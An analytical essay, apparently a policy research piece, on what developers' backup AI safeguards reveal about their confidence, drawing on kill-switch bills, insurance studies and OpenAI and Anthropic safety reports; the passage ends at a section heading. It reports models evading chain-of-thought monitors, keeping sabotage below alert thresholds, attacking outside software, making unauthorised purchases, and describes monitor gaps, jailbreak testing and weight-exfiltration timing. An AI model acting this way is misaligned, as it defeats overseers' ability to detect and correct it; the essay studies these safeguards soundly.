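Senate Bill 53 doesn't require a way to shut a model down. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one for the most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on kill switches and compulsory independent checks (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

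The federal *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make several low-tech backups compulsory. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report certain serious incidents, after which the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The bill would apply only to companies that offer others systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year.

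None of this is law yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee and that its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted to pass it before the session ended. Senator John Kennedy had a separate kill-switch bill in September, but Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported no timetable for a vote.

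If the House bill passed, an outsider would learn almost nothing about a developer from a stop control on a covered model, because confident and doubtful companies alike would have to build one. For now, legal duties explain why a company has safeguards much better than they explain why it chose a particular one. They explain especially poorly why OpenAI has a control that lets it halt a research model within 35 seconds, because neither California's law nor the European code specifies such a switch, and the House bill would not apply to a model that the company doesn't sell.

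Companies can also act before a law obliges them to. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the European code with what leading companies had already promised or done voluntarily, and collects passages from their public documents relevant to individual measures. Such voluntary steps don't rule out a legal motive, because the AI Act had been law since August 2024, and a company that adopted a safeguard in early 2025 could easily have had the coming rules in mind.

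A company might also buy a backup because it fears being found negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand judged an owner's negligence by what is in effect the cost-loss rule, but a court applies the rule after the accident and uses its own estimate of the probability. A company that privately puts *p* at 0.1 per cent may therefore buy a backup that is worthwhile only at 1 per cent, because it expects a jury to say 1 per cent. This motive would grow if Congress took up a Senate draft from September 2026, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), that would give AI companies a duty of care.

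American courts are wary of treating a precaution as an admission, which is the inference this subject invites. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone suing over an injury can't prove negligence by pointing to safety measures the defendant added afterwards. The committee that drafted the rule did so partly to avoid discouraging repairs. It also observed that a repair isn't really an admission, since people make repairs after pure accidents too, and it rejected the idea that because "the world gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been foolish before. The European code similarly states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

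A company might also choose a low-tech backup for the sake of its public image. Customers and journalists can understand a kill switch, but few of them can judge a classifier's error rate, so a company that mainly wanted to reassure people would favour crude measures that it could describe in a sentence. It could have this motive whether its safeguards were excellent or terrible, but the motive can't explain a backup that the company never mentions.

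### Do riskier people buy more protection?

If people bought protection mainly out of doubt, those with the most protection should turn out to need it most. Economists have tested this with insurance, where the standard theory predicts that customers who know they are high-risk will choose fuller cover.

In *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000), Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié studied about 20,000 French car insurance contracts from 1989, all held by people who had been driving for about three years or less. French drivers must insure against the harm they do to others, and some also buy comprehensive cover, which pays for damage to their own car. Chiappori and Salanié tested whether drivers with comprehensive cover caused more accidents than drivers without it, after allowing for what insurers knew about them, such as age, type of car and region. They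 ran several statistical tests and found no significant difference.

New drivers may not know how dangerous they are. In *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry (2006) could examine whether people know their own risk, because they had data on what people believed. In 1995, the survey they used asked about 5,000 older Americans, most in their seventies or eighties, to estimate their chance of moving into a nursing home within five years. It also recorded who had long-term care insurance and who had entered a home by 2000.

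People knew something about their own risk that insurers didn't. Those who thought they were more likely to enter a nursing home were more likely to do so, even among people whom an insurer would have rated alike, and they were also more likely to have insurance. Yet the insured as a group were no more likely to enter a home than the uninsured. Finkelstein and McGarry found that people who kept up with preventive health care, or who always wore a seat belt, bought more insurance and entered nursing homes less, which roughly offset the higher risk among buyers who expected to enter one.

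AI developers could show the same pattern, or a stronger one. In the invented example below, 200 developers differ in how cautious they are and in how well their primary safeguards work.

| Developers (50 in each group) | Yearly failure rate of the primary safeguard | Number that add human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, better safeguard | 1% | 40 |
| Cautious, worse safeguard | 2% | 50 |
| Less cautious, better safeguard | 4% | 5 |
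| Less cautious, worse safeguard | 8% | 15 |

Among equally cautious developers, those with worse safeguards add the checks more often, as the doubt reading predicts. But the average failure rate is about 2.5 per cent for the 110 developers with checks and about 5.2 per cent for the 90 without. An outsider who took the checks as a sign of weaker safeguards would therefore rank the two groups in the wrong order.

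We can't learn from the insurance studies how large this effect is among real AI companies, but they show that people's fears can influence what they buy even when a comparison of buyers with non-buyers doesn't reveal that influence. The long-term care study is the closer parallel, since a developer knows far more about its safeguards than the public does.

### The nuclear industry's liability cap

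Critics of nuclear power have drawn a similar inference for decades. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, required each large reactor's operator to buy as much private insurance as it could get, which was then $60 million. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the act capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. That same year, the Atomic Energy Commission estimated in a study known as WASH-740 that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Opponents such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked why an industry that called its reactors safe needed protection from liability for an accident.

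The Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) that, before the Price-Anderson Act passed, nuclear industry representatives told Congress that a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that they would have to leave the field unless the law limited their liability. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents to set premiums by, and could not risk all their capital on a single plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says that operators pay for the insurance themselves and that the act guarantees the public a source of compensation.

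The critics can't infer from the request for a cap that operators thought an accident was likely. Suppose an operator thought the $7 billion accident had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. Its average loss would be only $7,000 a year, but it would still want the cap, because a single accident would destroy the company. Asking for a cap also takes little effort, so even operators that trusted their reactors completely would have asked for one in case they were wrong.

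The threat to leave deserves more attention because leaving would have meant giving up profits. Suppose a utility expects to earn $10 million a year from a reactor and could lose everything it owns, worth $500 million, in an accident. If it cared only about average losses, it would leave only if it thought the yearly chance of an accident was above 2 per cent, or one every 50 years at each plant. It is hard to believe that utilities thought the danger was close to that high and still wanted to build reactors. More probably, their directors feared ruin out of proportion to its likelihood, or were exaggerating to get the law they wanted. Either way, we can't infer from the threat what they thought *p* was.

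A narrower version of the criticism still holds. By insisting on the cap, the companies showed that they took the worst case seriously enough to want someone else to bear part of the cost. The cap also weakened their own reason to prevent it. A backup reduces the harm itself, whereas a liability cap only changes who pays for it. An AI developer's stop control is more like the containment building around a reactor, which is meant to hold in radioactive material if the other protections fail.

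Congress has since required operators to share the cost of one another's accidents, up to a total of about $16 billion, and in 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065. The industry still wants a cap after more than sixty years of operating experience. That is not much more damning than its request in 1957, because a longer record mostly shows how often accidents happen, and the companies' fear of ruin depends on how bad one would be.

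### Telling the readings apart

A backup that changes with the test results would be evidence of doubt. Suppose a company's testers find a jailbreak that defeats its classifier, and the company assigns reviewers to the affected product within weeks. Later it retrains the classifier, which passes the tests again, and moves the reviewers back to other work. If the model's abilities, the number of users, the price of review and the law have all stayed the same, a change in the company's confidence is the obvious explanation. If the company were following a general engineering rule, it would have assigned the reviewers before the testers found anything and kept them there after the retraining.

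If a backup came from engineering habit, the developer would install it regardless of those results. The company would have a written rule, adopted before any tests of the model, that gives every model at a certain level of capability the same stop control. It would apply the rule whether a model's safeguard had never failed or had failed last week, and whether or not the country required the control.

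If a developer added the backup to meet a legal obligation, the backup should appear around the date the obligation began and on the models it covers, but not on similar models just below the threshold. A developer concerned about its reputation would instead favor visible measures, announcing its kill switch while neglecting equally useful precautions that outsiders never see.

The timing of a backup is seldom enough to show why a developer adopted it. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI halted some internal work with Astra, then unreleased, and announced isolated test environments and monitoring of the model's actions in training and evaluation. The EU's enforcement powers had taken effect days earlier, Lieu had introduced the kill-switch bill in July, and several companies had just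 disclosed security incidents involving their own models. OpenAI also said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, so the possible loss had grown too. OpenAI's treatment of a later model that is equally capable but performs much better in alignment tests would be more revealing. If the company relaxed the isolation for that model while the law stayed the same, that would suggest that doubt about alignment had been part of the reason for it. Relaxing it for a less capable model would not show this, because the possible loss would also have fallen.

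## What do developers' own documents say about the weight each layer carries?

Outsiders can't tell whether a company's backups respond to its test results without seeing those results. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of them, along with less informative statements. Some of these statements express confidence, such as OpenAI's belief that Astra's safeguards are good enough for release. Others describe a measure but not how often it works.

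OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, calls the protections on the GPT-6.2 models the company's "strongest safeguards yet" without giving a number. It also discloses that jailbreak resistance had slipped in testing, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly and adds that the adjustment solved only part of the problem. The disclosure is more informative than the superlative because it ties a change in a safeguard to a test result. But OpenAI changed the models' own refusals, which are the first layer and not a backup.

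### Refusals

OpenAI's most useful published figures are for the refusal training layer. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with the production classifiers switched off. Other AI models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September 2026.

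| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The first column understates how safe GPT-5.6 Sol was in ordinary use, because the attackers aimed at models of its generation. On a separate set of severe biology prompts, it responded safely about 94 per cent of the time. But refusals that fail against nine in ten determined attacks can't have been what kept skilled jailbreakers from obtaining dangerous biology. OpenAI said in September that it had greatly strengthened the system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6, including the activation classifiers, and that for Astra it had invested further in the model itself. Apparently, the classifiers provided most of the protection in July, and the refusals provided a much larger share by September.

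OpenAI's stated confidence hardly changed in the meantime. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI described its safeguards as enough to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", and it used nearly the same words about Astra. The phrase comes from the Preparedness Framework, the rulebook for severe risks that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It will therefore appear with released models whether OpenAI is relying mainly on the classifiers or on the refusals. That makes it weak evidence of which layer matters more, in the same Bayesian sense as the blocklist that nearly every developer runs.

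GPT-6 Sol is a better test case. OpenAI gave it the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol because it rated both models "High" in biology and cybersecurity capability. Yet GPT-6 Sol's own refusals stopped 86 per cent of the high-risk biology attacks, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose its backups according to how far it trusted its refusal training, this improvement should have given it a reason to relax some of them. Instead, the backups followed the capability level, as the engineering-habit explanation predicts. OpenAI may also have thought that a model that fails to refuse one attack in seven still needs all its backups. Either way, comparing only the two lists of safeguards would not show how much the refusals had improved.

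The *p* in the cost-loss rule covers a whole year and every attacker, so even a measured failure rate can't stand in for it. Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an AI agent will obey them, shows how much the unit matters. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of such attacks in its internal test, counted per query. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5 per cent for Astra, down from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used different attacks, so the two companies' figures can't be converted into each other. But even at OpenAI's own failure rate of 0.21 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 3 per cent, and a persistent attacker can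 make far more than 15.

### Classifiers, reviewers and bans

The documents give fewer figures for layers further from the model. OpenAI tested Astra's misuse classifiers on deliberately hard cases, including borderline conversations from real traffic and synthetic examples of abuse that OpenAI had not yet seen. The reasoning model that makes the final decision performed about as well as the one used with GPT-5.5, whereas refusals improved enormously.

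SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. SecureBio counted as refusals both outright blocks and answers that a panel of models judged to have no substance. The result is a fair measure of what a user would encounter, but readers can't tell from it whether the model or a classifier stopped a given request.

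OpenAI also tested extensively for jailbreaks. Four private firms attacked the safeguards with more access than a customer would have, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI also ran automated attackers that could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. Part of that automated effort alone used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The automated attackers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added mitigations. This is decent evidence that serious jailbreaks take a lot of resources to find, and it fits OpenAI's view that some will always exist.

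The Astra card only describes the low-tech backups. It gives no figures for how many accounts cross OpenAI's risk thresholds, how often a human reviewer overrules the automated system, or how many banned users come back. These figures would be useful because OpenAI's argument about biology relies on both refusals and bans to slow down a persistent attacker, and only the refusals have a measured failure rate.

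### Alignment and the monitor behind it

For risks that come from the model's own conduct, OpenAI ranks alignment above monitoring. It writes of alignment, "There is no substitute for this," and values monitoring mainly because it shows what models do.

The company supports this ranking with a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' past work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063 per cent of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Misbehaviour counts as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it, as when a model deletes files from cloud storage without asking. But the flags came from OpenAI's monitor, which reads the chain of thought, so any action the monitor misses doesn't count as a failure of alignment. OpenAI is thus measuring its primary safeguard with its backup, and a drop in flags could mean better behaviour,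 a monitor that misses more, or both.

OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. If later models continue the trend, the company expects to have "significantly reduced confidence" in its ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI thinks the alignment is improving but worries that the monitor, which is the backup, is getting worse. An outsider who took the monitor as a sign that OpenAI distrusts its alignment training would therefore have the emphasis almost backwards.

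Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about both. In some of the GPT-6.2 tests, the new Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring even better. Given these results, Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to have little value soon, if it has any now, in the cases that matter most. But Mowshowitz concedes that a monitor that sees a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Sol support this. When the company gave a monitor the full record and tailored the monitor to the test, it caught almost all the sabotage.

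The production monitor did less well, and a simpler backup depends on it. Inside OpenAI, a highest-priority alert pages the security team, and people can then stop the work. In tests that encouraged sabotage, GPT-6 Sol had some success keeping its actions below that priority. The human check doesn't help if nobody is paged, so it can fail together with the monitor.

OpenAI also doesn't run the monitor on Chat Completions, an interface in which Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. On a newer interface, some requests include nothing that links them into one conversation, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the work. In both cases, safety depends almost entirely on the model's alignment.

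How reliable this layer looks depends on the test and on how clear the instructions are. In OpenAI's own test, which planted tempting but forbidden targets in very hard hacking exercises, Astra never attacked them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated a hacking exercise that had internet access, apparently by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects or took similar steps in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the setting was a simulation, so the rate in real work could be lower.

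### Asking the user first

For one low-tech measure, the Astra card gives figures for models both with and without it. The measure is a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when OpenAI's agents should stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested the models in simulated workplace software, on tasks that had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions but could all be completed safely.

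| Share of tasks with a misaligned outcome | Without the policy | With the policy | Share of bad outcomes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

The last column is *r* in the cost-loss rule, calculated from the other two columns. In 1,000 such tasks, the policy would prevent about 108 bad outcomes with the older model but only about four with Astra. OpenAI still keeps the policy as the default for both.

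That is easy to justify without assuming that anyone distrusts Astra. The policy is worth having for Astra if the average bad outcome is more than 250 times as bad as the interruptions in an average task. An unauthorised payment could easily be that much worse than a few clicks. The test was harder than ordinary work, so the policy probably prevents fewer than four bad outcomes per 1,000 real tasks. That raises the required ratio, but the same reasoning applies. The policy also does little if the model ignores instructions.

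Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised purchases in 38 per cent of the relevant tests, compared with 7.4 per cent with it. For Astra, the figures were 6.8 and 4.3 per cent. By September, training prevented most of the purchases that the instructions had previously prevented, though a user would have seen much the same policy throughout.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

Developers have argued publicly that a set of layers is sufficient since at least May 2025, when Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) with the launch of Claude Opus 4. The model was released under ASL-3, the third tier in the company's scale of protections, which requires safeguards to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most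 likely paths to harm, but not on every path. It set no numerical target because, it said, nobody has real-world statistics on such attacks.

The argument is based on an attacker with basic scientific training who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. To get them, the attacker would need a universal jailbreak that left the model's abilities mostly intact. Anthropic says refusal training alone would not be much of an obstacle, noting that people had already published many jailbreaks that got around the refusals of most AI models. It therefore relies mainly on six further measures.

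| Measure | What it does | Evidence that Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | Results of human attacks; block rates |
| Offline monitoring | Uses stronger, slower classifiers to look for jailbreaks afterwards | Description only |
| Access controls | Staff vet customers who need exemptions from the classifiers | Description only |
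| Bug bounty | Pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a reported universal jailbreak | A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, with fixes |
| Threat intelligence | Contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys | Description only |
| Rapid response | Retrains the classifiers on variations of a new jailbreak | One test on past attacks |

The best evidence for the classifiers comes from a public challenge in which Anthropic asked people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded model. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each of the four spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited attackers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded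 model's.

Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make a model less useful. On seven of the eight questions in the challenge, jailbroken answers contained less of the expected detail than an unguarded model's answers. But contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the gap partly reflects where they chose to stop.

The classifiers that Anthropic put into service were smaller than these and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so the company warned that they might be less robust. To compare the two systems, it replayed attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bug bounty. The new system blocked 98.3 per cent, and the older one, which had survived the 3,000 hours, blocked 93.1 per cent. This is encouraging, but a recorded attack can't adapt to a new defence as a person would.

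To test rapid response, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from past attacks and divided them by date. It had a language model write variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation an hour or two, though deploying the classifier could take days. The new classifier also blocked harmless material more often, with false alarms on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

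Anthropic then took the unusual step of estimating how often its main defence could be bypassed. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. The upper end of that range is 73 days a year. This estimate is closer to a published *p* than anything in the Astra card, and it suggests that Anthropic did not consider its classifiers impregnable.

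Anthropic still judged the safeguards sufficient, because an attacker who needs help for three weeks would be able to get past them on only two to four of those days, and would probably get a weakened model even then. That conclusion depends at least as much on quick repairs and the assumption that attackers are slow as on the classifiers. If a novice could get a complete plan in one day and carry it out alone, blocking them for the rest of the week would make little difference. Anthropic said it could not be confident about how likely this was. It provisionally left such attacks out of its main analysis, but acknowledged that its protection against them was weaker.

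A small trial supports the claim that jailbreaks weaken the model. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a working jailbreak. Biosecurity experts graded the plans. The jailbreak group did no better than the search group, and the group with the unguarded model did much better than both. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may not weaken the model as much.

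Anthropic gives reasons, but no figures, for thinking that attackers are unlikely to succeed by finding their own jailbreak, buying one, stealing a trusted customer's access or stealing the weights. Readers must largely trust its judgment on these routes, whereas they can see which safeguards it relies on most against public jailbreaks.

The most useful passage for interpreting a backup lists things Anthropic might do if public exploits became excessive, jailbreaks became easy or the holes proved hard to patch. It might add further layers, such as "regular-expression-based filtering", a very low-tech method that searches text for fixed patterns. Anthropic therefore named a crude backup in advance as a possible response to lost confidence. If it had introduced one after a run of public jailbreaks, an outsider could reasonably have taken it as a sign of doubt. However, the list gives examples,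 not commitments, and elsewhere in the same report Anthropic allows for extra defences simply because threats change.

### A limit that assumes an intruder

The companion report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), covers the theft of model weights and describes a limit on outgoing data that could slow it. If a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, a thief using a link that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the company capped all outgoing traffic at one gigabyte an hour, the same theft would take 83 days, which would give defenders much more time to notice. A low cap is practical because a model's answers are mostly text, which takes up far less space than the weights.

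Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. It describes many of the main ones as established practice at other security-conscious organisations, but calls the limit on outgoing data "a more unique, experimental control". This distinction helps with the difficulty, raised earlier, that an extra backup stands out only against some industry norm. Anthropic could have adopted hardware keys and two-person approval because they are common practice, but that doesn't explain an experimental measure it had to work out for itself.

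Anthropic may have built the limit because it doubted its other controls. It designed the limit to work after the earlier layers have failed and an intruder is already inside. But engineers also plan for failures they consider unlikely, and Anthropic had other reasons to build the limit. Mapping its outgoing traffic made it better at detecting and responding to intrusions. The limit also prepares the company to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, which it may have to do one day. In the cost-loss rule, these gains belong to *B*, the benefits a backup would bring even if *p* were zero.

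Anthropic's controls were still preliminary in May 2025, so it would be a mistake to assume they already gave the protection the company hoped for. Anthropic published neither the limit nor the time it would need to notice a theft, and outsiders need both to do the calculation above for the real system. ASL-3 also leaves out nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders, who are probably the people most able to get that far into the network. Anthropic did report how much of its staff it commits to security. 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent that its own standard had anticipated.

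### Protection against an ability the model may not have

Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to these weapons. Before the launch, the company had decided to apply the stronger protections to its next leading model even if it had not yet found them necessary, because it wanted to have them ready in time and to start learning from their faults.

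OpenAI took the same approach that summer. In July, it wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat its new agent, which could browse the web and run code, as highly capable in biology and switch on the corresponding safeguards. In August, OpenAI did the same for GPT-5, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In these cases the developer doubted its knowledge of the model, which is different from doubting a safeguard. The cost-loss rule can take this into account. Let *c* be the chance, as the developer sees it, that the model has the dangerous ability at all. The backup is then worth buying when

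*c* × *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The invented programme of human checks costs $500 million a year and would prevent half of a $100 billion loss. Suppose a developer's trust in its safeguards stays the same, with *p* at 5 per cent. If the developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its current model has the ability, the checks save an expected $125 million, so it declines them. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the next model has the ability, they save an expected $1 billion, so it buys them.

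An outsider who overlooked *c* would also misjudge how much the developer trusts its safeguards. If the ability were certain, buying the checks would show that *p* is above 1 per cent. If the developer thinks the ability is only 40 per cent likely, buying them shows that *p* is above 2.5 per cent, because a company will pay the same amount to guard against a less likely danger only if it thinks its safeguards are more likely to fail. A precautionary backup is therefore poor evidence that confidence has *fallen*, but it shows that the developer's initial doubt was at least somewhat higher than if the ability were certain.

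The same caution applies when a developer removes a safeguard. Anthropic reserved the right to return to its lighter protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need the stronger ones. Such a change would have been evidence of how well the model understood biology, not of how reliable the classifiers were.

By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, so it strengthened the safeguards and limited access to the most advanced abilities. In biology, Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional thresholds for the Critical level, but OpenAI was already drawing up safeguards for a later model that might cross those thresholds.

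### What the companies keep to themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish edited versions of their reasoning. The safeguards section of the Astra card summarizes an internal report, which OpenAI's safety advisers and leadership drew on when they approved the release. Anthropic published a redacted version of its ASL-3 report. Both companies say the full text could help attackers, which is plainly true of some of it.

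Anthropic redacted the part of its argument that most needs checking, the details of its threat model. The 3,000 hours of attacks and the block rates are public. Anthropic treats an occasional bypass of its safeguards as tolerable because it claims an attacker needs weeks of help. A biosecurity expert outside the company can see that the conclusion depends on this claim but can't examine the scenarios behind it. Anthropic also withheld its account of how the safeguards hold up when partner companies host its models.

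OpenAI also withholds its biological scenarios, though it showed them to selected outsiders for comment. For misaligned behaviour, its card ranks the layers, so readers can see which one the company relies on. For misuse, the card reports how well Astra's refusals work alone and how the whole system did in SecureBio's test, but not how much each later layer adds. OpenAI must have some of this information, since its outside testers could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked them. A count of blocked attempts by stage would give the public a much better idea of how much each layer contributes, and OpenAI could publish it without describing any attack.

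## Can a backup hide a weak primary safeguard?

In late October 2026, three weeks before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards switched on, which let SecureBio test the layers separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares the variants' responses to a hazardous biology benchmark, in which an AI agent has to get around a biosecurity check. In one variant the biological classifiers were off, so only the model's own refusals could stop it from helping, and it refused 2.1 per cent of the requests. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them under the same conditions.

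SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem on 30 October, four days after getting access. SecureBio received updated configurations on 6 November, and the new variant with classifiers off refused every request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Refusal training | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Railfree", never released | Off | Off | 0% |
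| Early variant | On | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant | On | Off | 100% |
| Three production configurations | On | On | 100% |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a railfree model as one with no classifiers and no learned habit of refusing. The early variant refused barely more often than a railfree model, so its refusal training had almost no effect on this benchmark. The model was also quite able to do what the requests asked, since the railfree variant scored 69.8 per cent on the task, close to the 72.8 per cent of its GPT-6 counterpart.

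The 2.1 per cent figure slightly understates the early variant's caution, because in some cases the variant replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but points out that a user could still apply the same help to something harmful.

### What the finished product concealed

Someone using the finished product would have learned none of this, because the production configurations refused every request throughout the assessment. An outsider couldn't have inferred it from OpenAI's use of classifiers either, because OpenAI also ran them for GPT-6 Astra, which refused everything without them. The classifiers were equally likely to be present whether the model's own refusals were strong or weak, so their presence was no evidence either way.

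More tests of the finished product wouldn't have helped much. SecureBio now regularly runs BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts that experts have sorted by risk, on models from ten developers. Most scores barely moved between early October and early November 2026, but SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 per cent to about 57 per cent. Outsiders can tell from this that something changed, but not whether Anthropic retrained the model or loosened a classifier.

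A layer-off test, in which testers disable one safeguard to see what the others do alone, can separate the primary safeguard's effect from the backup's. OpenAI does this in its benchmark safety evaluations and jailbreak tests to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough. Testers may also turn safeguards off to find out how much harm a model could do. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the cyber safeguards and had models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The results are evidence of how badly the safeguards are needed, but they provide almost no evidence of how well the safeguards work.

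SecureBio's comparison of the variants also happened to test the classifiers. If the first production configurations had the same weak refusals as the early variant, as seems likely, then the classifiers alone must have stopped nearly all of the requests. But nobody in this benchmark was trying to trick the classifiers, so the result is weak evidence that they would stop a user with a good jailbreak.

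A weak safeguard behind a classifier matters once the classifier no longer blocks requests. SecureBio notes that a jailbreak could get past the classifier, or OpenAI could switch it off for a customer with trusted access. In the second case, anyone who stole that customer's login would face only the model's refusals. On this benchmark, the early variant would have complied with about 98% of requests.

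### Reliance or oversight?

We can't tell from the low refusal rate alone whether OpenAI let refusals weaken because it knew the classifiers would catch whatever got through. Much of what we know suggests that the weakening was a mistake.

The earlier models had refused this task completely, so OpenAI knew how to train the behaviour, and it restored it within about a week of hearing from SecureBio. It also gave an outside tester a variant with the classifiers off, which would be odd if it knew that the layer underneath was nearly useless and wanted to hide that. The training may even have been fine. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra so that it could make the model's refusals stricter for users it had flagged as high-risk. If GPT-6.2 Astra works the same way, a wrong setting in one test variant could have produced the low figure. This is only a guess, but it would explain the quick repair.

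However, OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, relying on classifiers to compensate for weaknesses in the model's refusals. In a later test, most biology jailbreaks overcame those refusals. Yet with its classifiers off, GPT-5.6 Sol still refused SecureBio's task outright. Accepting a model that skilled attackers can jailbreak is quite different from accepting one that rarely refuses in the first place.

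OpenAI repaired the model even though every production configuration was already blocking every request, which suggests that it cared about more than the finished product. But it also knew that SecureBio was going to publish, and a company worried about its reputation would have done the same.

We would know more if OpenAI published the lowest refusal rate it accepts with the classifiers off, and when it set that limit. If the early variant fell below an existing limit, it breached OpenAI's own standard. If there was no limit, OpenAI was relying on the classifiers in practice, whether or not anyone had decided to. SecureBio found that the refusal layer failed on one benchmark in one pre-release variant, and that the updated variant no longer failed there. This isn't enough to conclude that the refusals were weak across biology, or that OpenAI would have released the model in that state.

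### How a good backup can weaken the layer before it

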